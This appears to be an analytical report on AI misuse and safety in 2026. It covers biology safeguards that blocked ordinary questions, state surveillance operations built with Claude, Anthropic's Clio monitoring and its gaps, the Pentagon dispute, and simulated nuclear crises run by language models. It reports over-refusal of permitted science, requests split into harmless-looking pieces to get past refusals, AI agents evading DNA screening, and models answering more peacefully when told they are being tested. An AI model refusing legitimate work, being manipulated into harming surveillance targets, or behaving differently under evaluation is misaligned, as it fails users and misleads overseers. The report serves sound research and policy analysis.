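That precaution also hinders legitimate scientists. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that passes sensitive requests to a weaker model. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher, could not get it to answer even "hello", and suspected that the biology in his chat history was the reason. Another user reported that it would not explain mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Anthropic replied in Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* that it had needed to be "overly conservative" at first.

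Anthropic had estimated that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes users who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often a biologist would trigger the safeguards.

In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent, according to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*. The change mostly helped with health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. With Fable 5.1, the company announced an access program for advanced biology, developed with the US government, and said it would open enrollment to scientists soon.

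Researchers who are refused by one model can turn to another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the other models' answers, giving 85 percent to the best ones from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75 percent to Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question, but it suggests that when Claude refuses, Anthropic may now lose a customer while the user still gets a good answer elsewhere. A user with bad intentions could do the same, which makes it harder to justify blocking routine questions.

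### No quick patch for a pathogen

In the earlier simple model of software flaws, defenders gain in the long run because fixing a flaw removes it. No repair in biology is as complete. A scientist who discovers how a virus could become more dangerous doesn't prevent it from changing that way, and may show an attacker what to try.

The closest biological equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines approved in Western countries took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people. Firefox, by contrast, can update itself every week. A contagious pathogen also spreads without further effort from whoever released it, and it evolves, so a vaccine or drug that works at first may work less well later. Computer worms also spread by themselves,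 but they do not normally mutate to evade a patch.

Defenders therefore have to do much of their preparation before they know what the threat will be. Stockpiles of protective equipment and drugs take years to build, and some items expire before anyone needs them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

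Biology also has disadvantages for attackers that software doesn't. A failed experiment can take days or weeks to repeat. Attackers can't reliably aim a contagious pathogen, and it may spread back to their own country. Biological attacks are also a poor way to make money, which is what groups like ShinyHunters want. They should therefore be much rarer than cyberattacks, but a single success could do far more damage, so comparing only the number of attacks would understate the biological risk.

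### What still limits attackers

Successful biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is partly because few people want to commit mass murder and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Amodei worries that AI will supply that expertise.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera argues that expert advice from AI isn't enough to build a bioweapon. An attacker also has to obtain materials, grow a live organism, keep it stable, test it and deploy it, and most of these steps require equipment and hands-on skill. In Olvera's example, a plan with seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps still leaves the odds of success extremely low.

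That conclusion depends on how many steps AI improves. If AI raised the chance of success at two of the seven steps from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of overall success would rise from 0.8 to 2.5 percent. If it made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as the Active Site trial estimated for the tasks it tested, the overall chance would be 8.2 percent, about ten times the original. These calculations are only illustrative. The trial did not cover acquiring materials or deploying a weapon, its estimate is compatible with no benefit, and the AI group did not complete the core tasks more often. But the calculations show how small gains can compound if they occur at every step, which is why the trials need to measure more than planning.

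An attacker also has to avoid detection. Anyone who orders synthetic DNA may have to get past the supplier's screening, and the United States tightened its rules on such orders in 2026. AI may weaken this defense. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the typical human expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening. Evading screening in a test is easier than obtaining the material and using it unnoticed, but governments can't rely on screening unless they keep testing it against new models.

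These obstacles matter most to a lone attacker without training. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats misuse by states as a separate problem, and Anthropic's cases show why. The pox laboratory had high-containment facilities, and the bird-flu group probably had the virus. A government with such laboratories already has the people and materials that a novice lacks, so whether it makes a weapon depends much more on its decisions than on these obstacles. AI could still speed up its research, but no trial has yet measured by how much.

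## State surveillance carried out with an AI model

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic banned accounts that government offices, their contractors and surveillance companies had used to spy on people or build surveillance tools. These cases bear on two of the agenda's questions, *observing dual use* and *surveillance*. The second is whether AI makes spying cheaper, more effective or both. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and, as with the hacking cases, covers only operators the company caught.

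### Engineers, analysts and translators

One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude in place of an engineering team to build Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The platform can recognize a speaker who switches SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals to the national biometric registry. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the subscriber's request, the component that writes a dossier on any phone number doesn't require one by default.

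Claude designed the software but did not analyze the dossiers. AI models on the service's own machines write the dossiers, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work but left the platform running.

The Chinese offices mostly used Claude as an analyst. One religious affairs intelligence unit, which used to have many teams of analysts, now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its dossier templates had a heading for "grab handles", the Communist Party's term for leverage over a person. The unit also collected floor plans of religious venues.

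A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports for supervisors. A local state security bureau profiled activists abroad and asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote up its routine as a manual for the rest of the bureau. Another operator, probably a government contractor, had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and score them for political sensitivity.

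In Iran, two linked units used 16 accounts. One unit had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system in which each person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and has a tab labeled "action". The second unit, in Qom, used Claude to do its programming. Its main product was a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and harvested the identities of social media users.

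Claude did the work of translators and regional specialists in the Syria operation. The operator worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic, and wanted informants on armed Uyghur units that had joined the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region. The operator had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used them to profile people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in, and checked the deception while acting as an Arabic-speaking expert.

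The operator offered some people payment and singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Using relatives as pressure works only with help from China's domestic security services. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform. It believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### What Claude refused

| Operation | Labor replaced | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
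|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Engineers | No refusal reported | Designed the interception platform |
| Chinese religious affairs unit | Analysts, translators | No refusal reported | Wrote dossiers and daily digests |
| Chinese police and state security | Analysts, some programmers | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first | Named ten citizens for "control" after a rewritten request |
| Iranian units | Engineers, analysts | Explicit requests for profiles and propaganda | Built many of the surveillance tools |
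| Uyghurs in Syria | Translators, analysts | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | Profiled and helped to approach possible informants |

Claude was most likely to refuse when the purpose of a request was obvious. Building a browser extension or a web page for a database looks like ordinary programming, and the Iranian units got Claude to do much of that work, although it refused to write the profiles. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less often when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces across several sessions.

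But Claude did not always refuse when users stated their purpose. The Chinese state security bureau told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, and Claude wrote its briefings over many sessions. A police academy student made the request that produced the ten names. "Control" could mean stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for interrogation or monitoring their movements. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

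### Cheaper, or more effective?

Judging whether surveillance has become cheaper requires knowing the cost per target before and after the change. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated these costs for following a suspect's car in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They were responding to a US Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days, and they wanted a rule for when a new technique needs new legal limits.

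Bankston and Soltani based their estimates on an FBI agent's pay of about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars, which costs $275 an hour with running costs, or $184,800 for 28 days. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, so with a $40 service fee it costs $240 in total, 1/770 as much. A radio beeper costs $70,760 for 28 days because two agents still have to follow it around the clock. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a technique violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the one it replaces, though they admitted that the exact line was somewhat arbitrary.

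To simplify, they left out equipment and other fixed costs, which police spread over many cases, and the cost of reviewing the information afterward. AI reduced these costs in the 2026 cases. If an analyst spent 40 hours reviewing a month of GPS data at the same $50 an hour, the review would cost $2,000, more than eight times as much as the tracking.

Anthropic supplies only some of the numbers needed to repeat the calculation.

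| Input | What Anthropic reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with AI | One consultant in Mali, one religious affairs office | Hours, pay, size of the office |
| Staff without AI | "Many teams of analysts" | How many people, and their pay |
| Cost of the AI | Nothing | Subscriptions, computing |
| Targets | 25 million SIM cards, 6,388 profiles, thousands of investigations a month | How many depended on AI |
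| Accuracy | Nothing | Correct identifications, false matches |
| Harm to those watched | Little beyond the operators' plans | Arrests, threats, people who fell silent |

The 6,388 profiles come to about 17 a day, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people worked on them, how many of them involved Claude, or how many the unit had produced the year before. The unit itself claimed this number, and a security agency has reason to exaggerate its output.

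A better figure for the cost of automated reading comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarizes conversations with Claude and groups them by topic. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person spending two minutes on each would need 3,333 hours, which even at $5 an hour would cost about 340 times as much. Sorting conversations by topic is much easier than investigating a person, so this ratio does not apply to compiling a dossier. But the reading and sorting that a monitoring office does every day has very probably become more than ten times cheaper.

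In Mali, the consultant's use of Claude matters because a government that can't recruit a conventional surveillance team, or can't keep its work secret, may now need only one person. Cost per target doesn't measure this change, since even a $1 million team would have cost only four cents per SIM card. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes the barriers of recruitment and secrecy as falling as models get more powerful. The operators in the surveillance cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are weaker than Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos.

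There is less evidence that AI made surveillance more effective. Effective surveillance finds the right people and produces true and useful information about them, and Anthropic has no figures on either. One commercial system asked Claude to rate its confidence when it inferred a person's location and political leanings from their posts, but a high rating doesn't mean the inference was correct. The office that produces thousands of investigations a month may be producing mostly shallow ones. Even 2,000 a month is about 100 every working day, more than a small staff could check carefully.

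Even a small error rate produces many false matches when a system watches a whole country. Suppose Mali's service were looking for 1,000 people among 25 million SIM cards, and its software were right 99 percent of the time about both the people it wanted and everyone else. It would flag 990 of the 1,000, along with about 250,000 others. Such a list would be nearly useless to a police force that has to prove its cases in court, but a service that can detain people without proof might use it anyway, and the people it wrongly suspected would suffer for the errors. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but it doesn't link any of these cases to the platform.

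The Syrian operation is the best evidence of greater effectiveness, because the operator could not have held those conversations without the model. But a government can hire a translator, so much of this gain is also a cost saving. The same is true of the Iranian unit's 155,216 tweets, which enough employees could have read. Together, the cases support the claim that AI makes surveillance cheaper fairly well, though they give no reliable percentage. The claim that it makes surveillance more effective remains mostly unproven.

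Outside reporting supports one of the cases. In June, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. This makes the attribution more credible, but a sales brochure is weak evidence of how well the product works.

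### How Clio groups conversations

Claude can refuse only what it recognizes as harmful, so an operator who splits a project into parts that look harmless may get all of it done without a refusal. A company has to look across many conversations to catch this, which is the purpose of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

As Tamkin and colleagues explain, Clio first has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers with similar numbers. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any summary that still contains private information. Clio arranges the groups into broad and narrow categories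 for an analyst to browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

This version can show how common a kind of use is, but not who is responsible. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the company uses a different version for safety work, and that a small number of authorized staff can link its results to individual accounts. That version drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check. It exposed a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The conversations broke the rules only when taken together. Anthropic said it would not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group alone.

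Clio has also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other safeguards. The company's classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters and résumé advice, the latter apparently because résumés are full of personal details. But they caught only 31 percent of the conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic's staff could find these errors by looking into the groups that seemed wrong. The people in a Chinese or Iranian dossier have no such check on what a model wrote about them.

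In the spring of 2026, outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). They saw only categories and percentages, and were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked. They studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves. Nobody has yet used this access to study surveillance or repression. Anthropic also removed or altered a few categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't fully assess how well the safeguards work.

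### What investigators add, and what they miss

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The Malian consultant was one subscriber among millions, and finding someone like that usually takes an investigation of the account. Anthropic (2025) presents such investigations as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. Investigators used Clio together with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual exchanges and then summarizes the summaries.

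An investigation can establish who the user is and what the work is for. In the religious affairs case, one user had told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. In two of the police and state security cases, the accounts shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Investigations are slow, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of investigating attacks with little or no human involvement by January 1, 2027. The company will start with cyberattacks on some of its products, so automated investigations of surveillance may come later.

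Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their requests and answers, so investigators can't examine them later. Clio excludes them too. In June 2026, Anthropic began to keep data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, required its customers to share data with Anthropic before they could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule still applied only to Fable and Mythos models in November, and some customers could temporarily avoid it for Fable. Zero retention therefore remained available for the older models, and the surveillance operators had used models that the rule didn't cover.

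Anthropic's planned replacement has a different weakness, in that it would work badly if the customer were the one spying. Under *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses can keep the records in their own cloud storage while automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, and any warnings go to the customer. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to know. To limit the risk that a customer is spying, Anthropic chooses who is eligible and applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic. OpenAI is testing a system with a similar aim. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the data.

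Resellers are another gap. Clio once helped Anthropic find accounts that were selling unauthorized access to Claude, but a reseller mixes the requests of many people, and investigators may never learn who those people are. Open-weight models, which no developer can monitor, are the largest gap. Lakana 360 shows how they can be used alongside a monitored model. Anthropic could observe the consultant designing the platform with Claude, but it can't observe the local models that now write the dossiers. Observing the design stage can still be very useful if it happens early enough, as it did with the S2T system, which was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account.

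### Monitoring users to catch misuse

To detect surveillance better, an AI company has to watch its own users more closely. Its methods also resemble those of the surveillance it is looking for, since a Chinese monitoring office and Anthropic's safety team both use a model to read large amounts of text, summarize it, and pick out what a person should review. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse a system like Clio and that some users may find it invasive. An important difference is that a state can imprison someone over what it finds, while Anthropic can close their account. Anthropic also publishes its rules and restricts who can see the results, though users have to trust it to follow those rules.

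Even the version built for privacy can leak personal information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed this in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio loaded with synthetic medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring further protections. A team from Imperial College London separately audited the data from the spring pilot and could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

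In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He cited job advertisements and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One manager recalled that the risk-detection company Samdesk had warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that a protest would start early, so staff took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The other said he wanted security work to become "proactive and predictive", which Boguslaw called a "pre-crime" approach. Boguslaw contrasted this with Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

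Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process", which lets it notice early when someone's behavior is escalating.

The hotel story is weak evidence of repression. Many companies watch for protests near their executives, and changing a route doesn't stop anyone from protesting. The job advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism alongside terrorism and crime among the "global threats" the new employee would track and investigate. Neither source shows that Anthropic used conversations with Claude to find critics.

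Boguslaw describes one case in which a conversation led to a police report. A man told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police, and he later said he had been joking. Few people would want a company to ignore such a message, but companies have a reason to report too much, because they will face far more blame for overlooking a real attacker than for reporting a bad joke. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. That protected the man's privacy in one sense, but left the police to judge the threat from the company's account.

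## AI in military command: the Pentagon dispute and simulated crises

Anthropic's question about the *offense-defense balance* extends to AI in military command and control, which involves tracking both sides' forces, deciding what to do, and giving orders. Several armies already use AI this way in wars. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in court since the spring of 2026 over the company's limits on such use. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

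### From finding a target to striking it

American doctrine divides a strike into six steps. A force finds a possible target, fixes its location, tracks it, chooses a weapon and gets approval, attacks, and assesses the damage. AI helps mostly before the attack. Software can recognize vehicles in drone footage, combine reports from many sensors and suggest which unit should fire. Such programs are called decision-support systems because a person still decides. A fully autonomous weapon would choose a target and attack it without anyone's approval.

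The main American system is the Maven Smart System. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such tools a key part of how the United States struck thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta to combine battlefield data, and Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

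Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Claude also supported operations in the Iran war. Neither account explains what Claude did, so its importance to these operations is unclear.

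The line between decision support and autonomy depends on how much attention a person gives each decision. A cell of 2,000 people approving 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift can spend 16 hours of work on each target, while a cell of 20 has under ten minutes. According to early reports from Gaza, operators had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence threshold human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made the important decision when they set that threshold, before any particular target came up.

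### The two uses Anthropic refused

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", in CNBC's words. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth barred the company from Pentagon programs on February 27, according to a post on longform.social.

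In March, the government formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the government bar its contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

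Anthropic won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. Lin wrote that the government had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. The company lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), so contractors remain at risk despite the first ruling.

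In Washington, the government mainly argued that Anthropic could manipulate its own software. The government dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude Gov (the version for government customers) after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems, and rejected Anthropic's argument that the law requires malice.

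Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company also says the majority stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors.

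The point about updates is weak, because nearly every software supplier can send them. The refusals are a better argument. A commander needs to know before an operation which requests a model will turn down, and Anthropic's limits let a supplier make part of that decision. The Pentagon could avoid this by buying a different model. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons. A contractor that depended on Claude would therefore bring Anthropic's limits into the Pentagon's work even if the Pentagon itself used another model. Even so, a contractor whose software won't do the job already has a good reason to replace it.

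Michael's list also goes beyond autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two uses at the center of the dispute. Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits weapons design and development, so part of the complaint has a basis. But if the Pentagon's real objection is to that wider ban, a compromise on the two uses would not have settled the dispute.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on November 18 not to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to do so, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. No decision had become public by early December, and the designation remained in force. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in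 business. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or in the supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

The outcome will determine how much an American AI company loses by refusing a military use, but the Pentagon can build autonomous weapons with another company's model either way.

### Weapons projects that used Claude

Other armed forces and their suppliers tried to use Claude without permission. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes six cases of work on conventional weapons.

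| Where the users were | Purpose | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
| Russia | A swarm of armed drones | Simulation, with some code on real hardware |
| China | Planning how to jam radar and suppress air defenses | Working software |
| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal and draft specification |
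| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Orders and tender documents |
| China | Intelligence on foreign directed-energy weapons | Briefings for senior officials |

The Russian group, which Anthropic believes was a small team of freelancers, designed its drones to select and attack targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon build this kind of weapon with Claude. It could write that limit into a contract with the Pentagon, but it had to investigate to discover the Russian project.

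The Chinese planning software is the closest of the six cases to command and control. It ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts in the order they should be suppressed, and partway through the project its developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The torpedo project was defensive, at least in the narrow sense that it would protect ships. The cases show interest in AI for both attack and defense, but not which it helps more, because Anthropic reports no working weapon from any of them.

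Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the projects, but the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The Frontier Red Team has also started to test how well models can develop conventional weapons and locate people from fragments of information. It found consistent progress on simulated tasks of both kinds.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put ordinary language models in charge of invented nations and scored how far each one escalated. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the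 United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

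At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland. Opponents backed down after a nuclear-level action only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

The table counts each model's results. A model occupied 14 places in the tournament, because it played both sides of the game against itself.

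| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, with deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war only through the accident rule, after it had already chosen extreme actions, while Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most when a scenario set a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six player slots without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the change.

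The rules make the overall rate of nuclear use hard to interpret. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player who concedes therefore moves closer to defeat and gets nothing in return, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both gained from their compromise over Cuba. In some scenarios, the model was also told that the opportunity might not come again. The differences between models are better evidence, since all three played by the same rules, but 21 games are too few to measure those differences precisely.

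Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got a very different result with multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country the model advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were far more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

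GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which helps to explain the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a player had many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of games of that length, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent. Repetition therefore explains some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that retaliates.

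The answers were also unstable. The team asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a model only once would not know how typical its answer was. Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect real differences in how these states threaten to use their weapons.

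Telling a model that it is being tested changes its answers too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, and collected 12,800 answers. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. It also changed which factor most often had the largest influence on a model's ratings, from the chance of success (17 models) to civilian casualties (12 models). Real tests rarely include such a direct statement, but models that recognize a test on their own may shift in the same direction. A safety test would then make them look more peaceful than they are in use.

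### What happens when a person decides

Games between models leave out the human commander, who can ignore a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A commander chooses what to ask, knows things the model doesn't, and may be afraid of dying in the war. Payne suggests that lacking this fear could be one reason the models treated nuclear weapons so casually. An aggressive model might do no harm if the commander discounts its advice, or a great deal if a tired commander accepts it, and games between models can't show which is more likely.

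Researchers need human participants to study that. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a test in which they had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

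The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They switched 8.5 percent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues see this as some evidence that military education helps people trust AI by the right amount. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the cadets had less reason to change their answers, because they got 77 percent of the aircraft right in the practice rounds and the public got 52 percent. The cadets had also never commanded anyone in combat, and a one-line identification is much easier to judge than a page of well-written arguments from a language model.

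Too little trust in automated systems can also cause deaths. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

### Does AI help whoever strikes first?

Faster decisions favor whoever strikes first if that strike can destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. A missile launcher that moves every hour is fairly safe from an enemy who needs three hours to approve an attack, but not from one who needs ten minutes. If both sides can strike within ten minutes, each has reason to fear losing its launchers if it waits. Payne cites a related argument by Johnson that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and making the reasoning behind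 them harder to read. GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines adds to the worry, because a model may give its most aggressive advice when a commander has the least time to question it.

But speed also lets a defender move its launchers sooner or shoot back before the next wave. A state whose weapons can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, has much less reason to hurry. So the advantage of striking first depends as much on how well each side can protect its weapons as on how fast its software is.

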